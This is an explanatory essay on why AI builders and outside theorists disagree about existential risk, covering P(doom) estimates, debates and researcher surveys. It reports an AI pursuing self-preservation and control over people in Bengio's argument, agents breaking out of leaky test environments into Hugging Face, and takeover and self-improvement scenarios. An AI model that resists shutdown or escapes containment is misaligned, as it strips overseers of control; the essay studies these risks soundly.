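# Why practitioners and outside theorists disagree about AI risk

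## Who disagrees about AI risk, and four proposed explanations

Researchers, philosophers and forecasters have for years estimated the chance that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will wipe out humanity or permanently take control of its future. A person's own estimate, half-jokingly called their "P(doom)", can be anywhere from practically zero to near certainty. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who writes on AI safety, has given 99%, while Yann LeCun, who helped invent the methods behind today's systems, holds that the chance is effectively zero. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites both to show how far experts diverge.

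Several well-known AI builders do not fit a familiar account of this spread. On that account, builders stay calm because they know how AI works, and the alarm comes from philosophers and others who reason about it from outside. LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for their work on deep learning, the neural-network technology behind the current AI boom. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports that LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. *Does AI pose an existential risk?* (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025) starts from Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance that AI will cause human extinction within three decades.

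Paul Christiano's estimate covers a much shorter period. While at OpenAI, he helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. In a November 2026 interview, he described the risk of an AI takeover over the next year as "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation but stressed that he spoke as a private citizen (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

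### What the numbers measure

Hinton's figure concerns extinction and Christiano's concerns takeover, which some or most people might survive. The usual umbrella term, existential catastrophe, covers both. It means human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* breaks down a set of estimates Christiano published in 2023, which show how much the choice of outcome matters. He gave 22% to an AI takeover, 20% to most humans dying within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, and 46% to humanity having irreversibly spoiled its future in some way within those ten years. Of the 20%, 11 points came from takeover and 9 from other causes, such as a more destructive war. A journalist could fairly have reported any of the three estimates as Christiano's P(doom).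 Hinton's figures vary in a similar way. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes him giving 10% for AI wiping out humanity in the next 20 years and, on another occasion, more than 50% for "the existential threat", with no date.

Some estimates also hang on a condition. Bensinger and colleagues write for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long argued that advanced AI could end humanity. Their claim is that if researchers build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at everything, with anything like present methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction". That is a claim about what follows from building it, and a person could accept it while doubting that anyone will build it soon. Leaving aside catastrophes that need no superintelligence, the relation is

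P(catastrophe by 2050) = P(superintelligence by 2050) × P(catastrophe by 2050, given superintelligence by 2050).

Two researchers could agree that the last term is 40% and still report very different risks. If one gives superintelligence a 75% chance of arriving by 2050 and the other gives it 5%, they will report risks of 30% and 2%, even though they agree about how dangerous superintelligence would be. Estimates also depend on how people are expected to behave. Christiano's 10% allows for some caution, and he told Patel that the risk would be significantly higher if developers took no precautions that slowed them down.

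The same person can call AI both dangerous and safe. Reports on the subject usually separate two routes to disaster, as ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) does: AI systems that escape human control, and people who use AI to do harm, for instance by making a biological weapon. Someone may fear misuse and dismiss loss of control. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus holds that AI already does damage and carries many real risks, yet he regards extinction by 2030 as fantasy. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), he accepts that superintelligence will presumably come one day, but argues that nobody has explained convincingly how a hostile superintelligence would get from wanting to win to killing every human being. LeCun does not deny that OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. He told Forlini that the test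 environments meant to contain them were leaky and badly designed, and that such incidents are preventable.

### Who holds the estimates

The labels "builders" and "outsiders" are too coarse. Practitioners, whose main work is building, training or engineering machine-learning systems, themselves divide into two groups. Frontier-laboratory researchers work at the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The wider field consists of academic and industry AI researchers everywhere else. Michael I. Jordan, an emeritus professor at Berkeley and a pioneer of machine learning, belongs to the wider field. He called superintelligence a science-fiction term in an interview with Cerf (2026), *Michael I. Jordan on AI*. Evan Hubinger works at Anthropic, and in a post that Marcus reproduces, he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade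 above 10%. He wrote the post in September 2026 to support a departing colleague's warning. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that leading figures in the field also backed the warning.

Outside theorists assess the risk mainly through argument, using tools from philosophy, decision theory or economics, and do not build AI systems. MIRI's writers are the best-known example. Safety researchers work on preventing harm from AI, and may be practitioners, theorists or both. Superforecasters are generalists with a measured record of accurate short-range forecasts, mostly about politics and economics. They have no special knowledge of AI, so organisers of forecasting studies like to compare them with people who do.

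Many of the most influential people in the dispute belong to more than one group. Christiano led alignment work (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend) at OpenAI, later ran AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute, and now heads the Alignment Research Center, a research non-profit. He has been a practitioner, a safety researcher, a theorist and an official, and he now helps to oversee a laboratory. Hubinger is both a frontier-laboratory researcher and a safety researcher. People who run surveys have to assign such people to a group, and their choice affects the averages. If they count the laboratories' safety staff as safety researchers, the remaining laboratory staff may well appear less worried about AI risk than laboratory staff as a whole.

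### Four explanations and two rivals

Jordan told Cerf that the young people who voice alarm about AI do no real engineering, that many of them come from philosophy or the humanities, that they move in Silicon Valley circles where talk of doom is common, and that they know a dramatic resignation will bring them attention. These are separate explanations of the alarm, and different evidence bears on each.

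The proximity explanation is that working closely with a technology changes how risky it seems, in either direction. Daily work may calm people, because they see how limited and fixable the systems are, or alarm them, because they see behaviour that nobody designed. One reason to expect alarm is the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's "certainty trough", in which a technology's makers are less certain of it than its committed users are. Because proximity could either raise or lower concern, a difference between builders and outsiders does little to support the explanation. Stronger evidence would be individuals changing their risk estimates as they gain hands-on experience.

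Under the selection explanation, people with different prior beliefs enter different groups, leave them at different rates, or answer surveys at different rates (known as non-response bias), so the groups can disagree even if nobody has learned anything. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, apply this idea to both AI researchers and forecasters in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They argue that a belief that AI can change the world draws people into AI research, and that a high P(doom) may draw people into forecasting. If selection explains the whole difference, the difference exists before people enter and does not grow with experience. Two complications make this hard to check. When worried staff resign, the veterans who remain look calmer than the newcomers although no individual has changed their mind, so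 a snapshot of junior and senior staff can look like evidence for the proximity explanation. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that a community keeps reinforcing its message after people join, and this social influence could widen a gap over the years without any contribution from technical work.

The reference-class explanation concerns the set of past cases, or reference class, that someone uses to estimate the probability of a new case. An insurer, for example, prices a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. For rarer events, it is less clear which class to use. Narayanan and Kapoor borrow an example from Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who identified superforecasters. To estimate the chance that Greece would leave the euro, an analyst could have looked at failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements, or forced currency conversions. For AI, people have proposed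 the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution, and accidents with mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reject all of these as a basis for a probability estimate because none bears on whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas Groff (2023) estimated the starting probability of human extinction by 2070 from artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the full range of human abilities). His estimates ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on which comparisons he used and how he combined them. For such AI gaining control over the resources that humans now hold, the range was 5% to 60%. Two careful people could therefore read the same facts and still give probabilities of extinction that differ hundreds of times over. If reference classes cause the dispute, people should still disagree after sharing information,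 and their estimates should depend on the comparison each of them chooses.

According to the incentive explanation, money, career or standing pushes people toward more or less worry about AI. These incentives may change what people sincerely think or only what they say. Employees with shares in an AI company have reason to find its product safe. But Jordan says the companies also use talk of doom to attract attention and to prepare excuses for future shareholders, and Marcus adds that the people who warn of extinction have raised very large sums. Because an incentive can be found for almost any opinion, pointing to one proves little. The explanation is supported only if views change when money or standing changes.

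Two rival explanations don't assume that the two sides differ in temperament, method or motive. The first is that people may not know the other side's arguments. Critics usually say this about machine-learning researchers who have never read the safety literature, but Marcus thinks the people who predict extinction know nothing about how wars work. The second is that the two sides may be answering different questions, one about extinction this century and the other about takeover once superintelligence exists, in which case part of the disagreement comes from how the questions are worded.

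| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Proximity | A person's estimate changes with hands-on work | Estimates stay put as the same people gain experience |
| Selection | The difference exists before entry and does not grow with experience | Entrants to different groups start out with similar estimates |
| Reference classes | The difference survives shared information and follows the comparison each person chooses | People who accept the same comparison differ just as much |
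| Incentives | Views shift when money or standing shifts | Views hold steady through large gains and losses |
| Unfamiliar arguments (rival) | The gap narrows when people learn the other side's case | Opponents who know each other's case well stay far apart |
| Different questions (rival) | The gap narrows when everyone answers about the same outcome, date and condition | The gap persists under identical wording |

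Several of these explanations can be true at once. For example, selection could create the initial gap between two groups, and experience could later change some members' views.

### What the origin of a belief can show

Participants in the dispute often use such explanations as refutations. LeCun told Forlini that people in AI safety usually have an agenda to push, and traced it to effective altruism, a philosophical movement with a strong interest in AI risk. Even if he is right about where the worry comes from, it does not follow that the worry is mistaken. Logicians call it the genetic fallacy to reject (or, on some definitions, accept) a belief because of how it arose.

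Klement's *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* (2002) explains why the inference usually fails and when it succeeds. If a belief comes from a reliable process, such as looking at a nearby object in daylight, its origin is good evidence that it is true. But an unreliable origin is not good evidence that a belief is false, because unreliable processes, such as wishful thinking or consulting a toy that answers at random, produce true beliefs as well as false ones. To conclude that a belief is false, a critic would have to show that the process behind it is "anti-reliable", meaning that it produces falsehoods much more often than truths, and such processes are rare. Suppose a laboratory's staff would call its models safe whether or not they were. Their assurance would then carry no information, so it should make a listener neither more nor less confident that the models are safe.

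A speaker's honesty and position matter when we are asked to take their word for something, but their arguments can be judged regardless of who makes them, a distinction that Fallacy Files' *Genetic Fallacy* explains. Most of what the public hears about AI risk is testimony, such as "I put it at 10%." In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman studied how a layperson can choose between rival experts. He lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials and appraisals by third parties, interests and biases, and past record. If the layperson knows only that one expert is clearly biased and the other is not, Goldman thinks it right to trust the unbiased one. He warns that a bias across a whole research community is much harder for an outsider to detect, because the colleagues who might vouch for a claim share the bias.

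Selection affects how much weight the agreement of many experts deserves. Suppose a listener gives a claim a 10% chance of being true, and an expert is three times as likely to assert it if it is true as if it is false. Hearing the expert should raise the listener's estimate to 25%, and hearing a second, equally reliable expert who reasons independently should raise it to 50%. But if the second expert would repeat the first's claim just as readily when it is false, the repetition is no evidence, and the estimate should stay at 25% however many others do the same. Goldman requires only partial independence, so a colleague who hears the first expert's reasons, looks for flaws in them and still agrees does add weight. A hundred signatures from one close-knit community, whether worried or calm about AI, may therefore be little more evidence than a handful.

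Goldman thinks past record may be the best of the five guides, because anyone may later be able to check claims that only experts can judge today. His example is a solar eclipse predicted far in advance, which people in the street can confirm on the day. If a forecast of human extinction comes true, nobody will be left to check it, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that skill at predicting elections carries over to such a different event. Laypeople therefore have to rely more on the arguments. They often cannot test the technical premises, but they can see whether one side answers each objection while the other leaves objections unanswered. Goldman counts this as a real but inconclusive sign of greater expertise, and cautions that a polished debater can fake it.

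## Public debates and the comparisons each side reasons from

Superintelligence has no precedent, so both sides reason from comparisons. People who compare AI to a jet engine expect engineers to make it safe through testing and repair, while those who compare it to a cleverer species think of what humans have done to other animals. Public exchanges since 2015 show which comparisons each side prefers and how its opponents answer them.

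### Mars, looms and asteroids

Andrew Ng taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google before moving to the Chinese search company Baidu. In early 2015 he told Splinter, in *The case against killer robots*, that he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. Either might be a serious problem in hundreds of years, but he saw no productive way to work on it now. Speaking as one of "those of us shipping AI technology", he saw no realistic path from their software to an evil machine. Part of his evidence was that translation programs trained on more parallel English and Chinese text than a person could read in a lifetime still translated far worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He concluded that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms.

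New methods arrived within a few years. Even Narayanan and Kapoor, who reject most talk of superintelligence, write in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that large language models have made it relatively trivial to develop a translation program.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, answered Ng's Mars remark in 2019 in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*. He argued that the right time to start work on a danger depends on how long the solution will take as well as on when the danger will arrive. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to begin. He also thought Ng's comparison was misleading because nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, whereas companies and universities are spending heavily to make AI more capable. A closer parallel, he wrote, would be a plan to move the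 human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe, drink or eat there.

In 2016, Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, used expert opinion to argue against *Superintelligence* (2014), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom's detailed case for taking the risk seriously. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, a professional society sent 193 of its fellows a single question on Etzioni's behalf, asking when "we will achieve Superintelligence", and 80 replied. None chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose never. Etzioni described anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon, and BioEdge reported that 92% of the experts had put superintelligence there.

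Russell and Allan Dafoe, then a political scientist at Yale, replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni had not asked anyone whether AI was a threat. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years", and he was worried. They added that the same data would have supported a headline that 75% of experts think superintelligence is inevitable. Much of this exchange therefore fits the rival explanation that the two sides are answering different questions. Etzioni asked experts when superintelligence might arrive, while Bostrom had written about what would happen if it did.

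Both sides also appealed to history. Russell quotes Etzioni tracing the worry to an old fear of new technology, from weavers who threw their shoes into mechanical looms to people who now dread killer robots. This compares AI risk to past predictions of doom that failed. Dafoe and Russell gave an example of the opposite mistake. On 11 September 1933 Lord Rutherford, perhaps the world's leading nuclear physicist, dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine", and less than a day later Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction. Neither side worked out what share of all warnings about new technologies, or of all expert dismissals, proved wrong, which they would need to do to get a probability from either kind of story.

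Dafoe and Russell argued that the danger lies in deploying an optimiser more intelligent than the people who chose its objectives, which they thought would be unpredictable and perhaps irreversible. Their comparison with Chernobyl shows that a powerful technology can fail badly in an advanced society. It doesn't show that such a failure could be irreversible, because people survived to study the accident and other reactors kept running. AI would be worse than nuclear power in this respect only if its first serious failure left nobody able to correct it.

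### The Munk debate

In June 2023 four researchers debated in Toronto whether AI research and development "poses an existential threat". Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* lists Yoshua Bengio and the MIT physicist Max Tegmark in favour, and Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI and complex systems at the Santa Fe Institute, against. *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* gives the audience's opening vote as 67% for the motion and 33% against. Griffiths (2023) interviewed all four speakers beforehand about the cases they planned to make.

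LeCun called AI safety "just another engineering problem." He argued that nobody had yet invented the design for human-level AI, so asking how to make it safe was like asking in 1930 how to make turbojets safe. He expected builders to start with systems much less intelligent than people, run them in isolation where they could be switched off, and make them smarter step by step. If they could not make such a machine safe, they would not build it, just as engineers had abandoned nuclear-powered cars and rockets. He also did not expect AI to want power. In his view, humans seek dominance because they evolved as a social species with hierarchies, and engineers have no need to copy that trait.

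When humans have driven other species extinct, Tegmark said, it has usually been a by-product of something else, such as cutting down a rainforest for money. He argued that an AI relentlessly pursuing a badly chosen goal could do the same to humans. He also argued against trusting AI developers by comparing them to drug companies. Those companies had once asked for the public's trust too, he told Griffiths, and governments imposed strict rules only after dangerous medicines had killed many people. Products can become safe through repeated correction, but the correction often comes after people have died, and it is possible only if others survive to make it.

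Bengio said that all earlier technologies were subservient to humans by construction, since they could not think for themselves. An AI might resist control even without a built-in wish to dominate. Whatever its goal, it has a reason to keep itself running until it achieves that goal, and therefore to control its surroundings, including people. In response to such worries, Mitchell said that AI systems are tools without desires, and that modern society's many layers of institutions and technologies protect it against sudden shocks. She thought deliberate misuse was the only plausible route to catastrophe, and doubted that even misuse could destroy humanity. A commenter on *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, writing from memory, said that on stage she also cited past fears that had proved overblown.

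Bengio and LeCun agreed about more than the debate format suggested. Neither thought the systems of 2023 were dangerous in themselves in the way the motion implied, and both thought they lacked important components of intelligence. LeCun told Griffiths that large language models like ChatGPT would be "intrinsically unsafe" if scaling them up were enough to reach human-level intelligence, but he did not believe it would be. He bet that more controllable designs would replace them within five years, and said that he had a solution in mind, though nobody had built it. His calm therefore depended on a forecast about which kind of machine would reach human level first. That question is a crux, meaning that its answer would bring the estimates of people who disagree closer together. If scaled-up language models get there first, they would be unsafe by LeCun's own account, and he could take little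 reassurance from the turbojet comparison.

### A cleverer species or a normal technology

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI put their view in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to *Contra Collier on IABIED*, MIRI predicts extinction even if a careful Western company builds the superintelligence, and sees a verifiable worldwide halt to large-scale AI development as the only rational response. In an interview that Newport quotes in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, Yudkowsky compares humans to ants, saying that people who put up a skyscraper where there used to be an ant heap are not trying to kill the ants. The comparison treats superintelligence as a more capable agent, and the book's title implies that nobody would survive the first failure to learn from it.

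Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, and reject the view of it as a separate species. They distinguish between inventing methods, developing products, and the slow spread of those products through society. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electric motors did little for productivity, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects on the economy to take decades as well.

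Narayanan and Kapoor also dispute the idea that intelligence brings control. They argue that modern humans are biologically much like their distant ancestors and are more powerful because of better knowledge and tools. They therefore think safety depends on how much power people give an AI system. They accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep growing indefinitely. Writers who fear superintelligence doubt that anyone can keep a highly capable system from gaining dangerous power, so they concentrate on making its goals safe. Narayanan and Kapoor would limit its power through audits, monitoring, restricted access and automatic shut-offs. They expect competing companies to cut corners on safety, as companies once did in meatpacking, mining, steamboats and aviation, and they expect regulation to correct this in AI as it did in those industries.

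The two positions conflict less directly than their titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they regard as the median outcome, give no probabilities, and say they do not know what comes after it. A reader could agree that AI will most likely be normal and still see a 10% chance of catastrophe. The history of electric motors is good evidence about how fast factories change but little evidence about whether a capable system could escape control. The two sides do disagree about superintelligence, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider incoherent as usually conceived. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects AI to enter a loop of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, within 2 to 10 years. The group's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* holds that such a loop would invalidate any calculation about what AI cannot do.

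The journalist Derek Thompson accepted the comparison with ordinary technologies for jobs and growth but rejected it for safety. Replying in 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan granted that slow adoption does not protect against misuse, since an attacker can do harm without first reorganising a company. On misuse they argue from computer security, where automated tools have found software flaws at superhuman scale for years and society coped because defenders had the tools too. They admit that the early internet was rough and that 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. People can therefore agree that AI resembles electricity in one respect and still need a different comparison for a risk they disagree about.

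### The warnings of September 2026

In September 2026, staff at the frontier laboratories were publicly warning about AI. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the company of gambling with people's lives, his colleague Evan Hubinger published the estimate of more than 10% described in the previous section, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that AI might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. On 21 September, a technology journalist replied to all three in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026). Franzen argued that an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value humanity's existence, and that even if it did turn hostile, people could fight back with other, equally powerful AI systems. Franzen was more afraid of humans who use AI to kill or oppress one another.

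Franzen also imagined a more capable agent, but a benevolent one. Russell had rejected that hope in 2019 with an argument from the philosopher David Hume that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis. Russell noted that making a self-driving car a better driver will not make it start refusing to go to addresses divisible by 17. The thesis shows only that intelligence does not guarantee good goals, not how likely a company's training methods are to produce them.

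Vincent Conitzer, an academic AI researcher and game theorist, doubts that anyone can yet say how a vastly more capable AI would behave. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) suggests that such an AI might conceive of the world so differently from humans that asking them for guidance would be like asking a dog whether its owner should move to Japan or Turkey.

In October 2026 Conitzer joined a working group of people worried about AI, who tried to list the conditions under which it would make sense to let AI improve itself. Their suggestions ranged from fixing cybersecurity weaknesses to making sure the AI would not use space probes to take over most of the universe. Conitzer thinks the members had different futures in mind even though they shared the worry. Some pictured a stronger version of today's software, some an AI that runs factories and robots, and some a mind whose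 ideas people could not follow.

### Inside views, outside views and the choice of class

In psychology, an inside view is an estimate that starts from the details of a case, and an outside view is one that starts from the record of similar cases. Someone planning a new kitchen takes the inside view by adding up the days each job should need, and the outside view by asking how long the neighbours' kitchens took. The outside view often helps because planners tend to leave out delays they cannot foresee.

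Both sides of the AI dispute use both the inside view and the outside view. Ng took an inside view when he looked at his software and saw no path to disaster, and so did Bengio when he reasoned step by step from a goal to self-preservation. LeCun's comparison to turbojets, Narayanan and Kapoor's to electricity, and Tegmark's to lost species are all outside views.

It can be hard to choose a reference class for an outside view, as with Greece and the euro. This is called the reference-class problem. A narrower class contains cases more like the one being judged, but fewer of them, and there are no past cases of machines more capable than their makers. People therefore have to argue that the cases they chose share with AI whatever feature would decide the outcome, which requires an inside view of how AI works. For example, a comparison between AI's relation to humans and humans' relation to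 chimpanzees has to account for the fact that chimpanzees did not design humans to serve them. Whether that difference matters depends on how reliably engineers can give an AI the goals they intend.

| Comparison | Who has used it | What must hold for it to fit AI |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered products made safe by iteration | LeCun, Etzioni | Early failures are small enough to repair |
| General-purpose technologies | Narayanan and Kapoor | People can limit the power of very capable systems |
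| Failed predictions of doom | Etzioni, perhaps Mitchell | Today's warnings have no better grounds than the old ones |
| A more capable species or agent | Russell, Tegmark, Yudkowsky | AI pursues goals that conflict with human interests |
| Systems whose first failure nobody can correct | Dafoe and Russell, Yudkowsky and Soares | Lesser failures do not give enough warning first |

### An illustration with Laplace's rule

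A rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace shows how much the choice of class can matter. It estimates the probability of an event that has not happened in any of n earlier cases. The rule starts by treating every possible frequency p, from 0 to 1, as equally likely. After n cases without a catastrophe, the average of the frequencies that remain plausible, weighted by how well each fits the record, is

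P(catastrophe in the next case) = ∫ p(1 − p)ⁿ dp ÷ ∫ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 2),

where both integrals run from 0 to 1.

The counts in this example are invented, and the results are not estimates of the risk from AI. Suppose an analyst counts 24 general-purpose technologies, none of which wiped out humanity. Laplace's rule of succession then gives a probability of 1/26, or about 3.8%, that the next one will. Another analyst counts the years people used each technology, reaches 2,000 technology-years, and gets 1/2,002, or about 0.05%, for the next technology-year.

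The 0.05% figure looks about 77 times smaller than the 3.8% figure, mostly because it covers one year, while the 3.8% covers a technology's whole period of use. The 2,000 years average about 83 for each of the 24 technologies, and the same rule gives a chance of 83/2,084, or about 4%, of at least one catastrophe in the next 83 years. The two analysts therefore nearly agree, even though their figures would seem far apart if a newspaper printed them side by side.

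Changing the class itself also changes the estimate, and no change of units can remove that difference. If the analyst counted 1,000 notable inventions, the rule would give about 0.1% for the next one. If the analyst counted only machines more capable than their makers, there would be no cases, and the rule would give its starting assumption of 50%.

Human extinction poses a deeper problem, because it could never appear in such a record. If each general-purpose technology had carried a 10% chance of wiping out humanity, the chance of surviving all 24 would be about 8%. With a 1% risk each time, it would be about 79%. In either case, anyone alive to count would find zero extinctions, so they could not tell from the count alone which risk they had faced. Philosophers disagree about whether people should also treat their own survival as evidence that the risk was low. Russell lists a related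 argument among those that hardly merit refutation: machines have never killed millions of humans, so they never will. The absence of such a disaster is a little more informative than the absence of extinction, since a disaster on that scale would have left survivors to report it.

People can record smaller accidents, near misses and losses of control that they survive. These are evidence about the larger danger if large failures usually follow small ones. LeCun expects that they do, and Yudkowsky denies it. The record of species has the opposite bias. It contains many extinctions partly because humans, who keep the record, were not among the victims.

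### Whether the comparison follows the occupation

If building AI led people to think of it as a product, practitioners would compare it to turbojets and outside theorists would compare it to rival species. Some of the best-known disputants fit this pattern, including Ng and LeCun, who build AI, and Bostrom and Yudkowsky, who reason about it from outside. Etzioni has continued to view AI as a tool through years of rapid progress. He compared it to a power saw or a modern car in the Technology Policy Institute's *AI Separating Hype from Reality*, and described AI agents as "power tools, but still tools" in GeekWire's *Agents, OpenAI, deepfakes, and the messy reality of the AI boom*.

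Many practitioners and other AI researchers do not fit this division. Bengio, Russell and Conitzer all reason from agents. Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* also includes David McAllester, whose work influenced the algorithms of the chess computer Deep Blue, and who thought intelligent machines would inevitably design smarter versions of themselves. Russell's list of people who raised concerns includes Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and Marvin Minsky, all founders of computing or AI.

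Some outsiders reason from ordinary technology. The psychologist Steven Pinker trusts the "culture of safety in advanced societies" to deal with AI's serious risks. Russell answers that such a culture, where it works, consists of people pointing out possible failures and finding ways to prevent them. The philosopher Don Howard argued that the market wants AI for specific tasks, such as translation or medical diagnosis, and that nobody was trying to build an AI that does everything. He wrote in *Apocalyptomania* that he expected this trend to continue, but it did not. Conitzer quotes a company that now advertises "self-improving superintelligence" as its purpose.

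The history of the field may explain some researchers' caution better than their daily work does. Conitzer recalls that participants at a 2017 conference in Asilomar fell into three groups: technology companies, academic AI researchers and futurists. The academics disliked speculation because earlier researchers had promised too much and damaged the field's reputation in the slumps known as "AI winters". *Facing AI extinction* (2023), by someone with ten years in the field, also attributes researchers' lack of worry mainly to culture and history, because after several failed waves of hype most had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded. Both accounts come from people who take the danger seriously and may be inclined to explain their colleagues' calm this way. Conitzer adds that the groups are harder to tell apart now that AI can do much that academics once thought speculative.

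The argument between LeCun and Bengio gives some support to the reference-class explanation. They had similar expertise, shared a prize for related work and knew each other's views, yet they chose different comparisons and reached different conclusions. But people may choose a comparison to justify a conclusion they already hold. Someone who is calm about AI because of temperament or loyalty to the field might cite turbojets when an interviewer asks why. To tell whether a comparison caused a conclusion or only justified it, researchers would need to see whether people's estimates change after they accept a new comparison. Bengio told Griffiths that recent advances had changed his mind about the danger, but a single recollection cannot show whether the new comparison or the new estimate came first. One evening on stage also cannot show whether opponents would converge after months of discussion.

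Debates also cannot show how common each view is, because organisers choose speakers who disagree. The Munk Debates put two researchers on each side, and would have needed two on each side even if most of the field agreed. If 90 of 100 engineers compared AI to turbojets and the other 10 compared it to a rival species, an organiser who wanted a debate would still invite one from each group. Counterexamples refute the claim that builders always reason from products, but builders might still usually do so.

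## Large surveys of AI researchers

Surveys, unlike debates, can show how many researchers hold each view. The best-known surveys of AI researchers come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. Katja Grace led them in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In October 2025 she wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the 2024 results were "coming soon", and the 2023 survey still appears to be the latest with published results.

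For the 2022 edition, the group wrote to people who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that 738 took part, or 17% of those contacted. In 2023 the group added three more conferences and a journal, wrote to around 20,000 researchers, and heard from 2,778 of them, or 15%. The questions have hardly changed since 2016, so the editions can be compared. The respondents are practitioners from universities and companies, and presumably only a small share are researchers at frontier laboratories.

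### The chance of catastrophe

Nearly every respondent in 2023 answered two questions about the worst outcomes. For one, they assumed that "high-level machine intelligence" would exist at some point, meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". For the other, they gave a probability for "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". AI Impacts randomly assigned each person one of three versions of this question.

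| What AI Impacts asked about in 2023 | Answers | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| An "extremely bad" outcome, assuming high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| Extinction or similar disempowerment caused by AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, caused by human inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| The same, caused by AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

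The 10% median could be due to chance, even though losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction and so cannot be more likely than extinction from AI in general. Different people answered the two versions, and people tend to give round numbers such as 5% or 10%, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once half the group answers 10% or more. The share who did so was 47% for the general version and 51% for the version about losing control. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* offered the same explanation for a similar gap the year before.

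The mean answer to the general version of the question was 16.2%, more than three times the median, because a minority gave very high estimates. A journalist who reports the mean will therefore give quite a different picture from one who reports the median. It is also unclear how much of either figure refers to literal extinction. Grace says that some respondents wrote in other disasters, and that AI researchers commonly seem more concerned about things other than extinction.

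Even so, 68% of respondents in 2023 thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48% still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, so about a third of the whole sample (0.68 × 0.48) held both views. When asked how far concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstandings of AI research, 55% answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely", though a researcher can believe this and still see a real chance of disaster.

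Researchers' median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. But their median for an extremely good outcome fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022. The share who wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023.

ChatGPT came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The date by which respondents saw an even chance of high-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 to 2047, but the mean probability they gave to an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%. These results are compatible because respondents answered the question about outcomes on the assumption that such machines will exist. The fall is evidence against the idea that impressive new systems were enough by themselves to alarm the field.

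Seniority had little effect on the probability respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome. That counts a little against the proximity explanation, though an effect of experience could be hidden if worried staff leave, or if experience makes some people more worried and others less. Respondents who had thought more about AI risk gave higher estimates. They may have learned something that worried them, or read about the risk because they were already worried.

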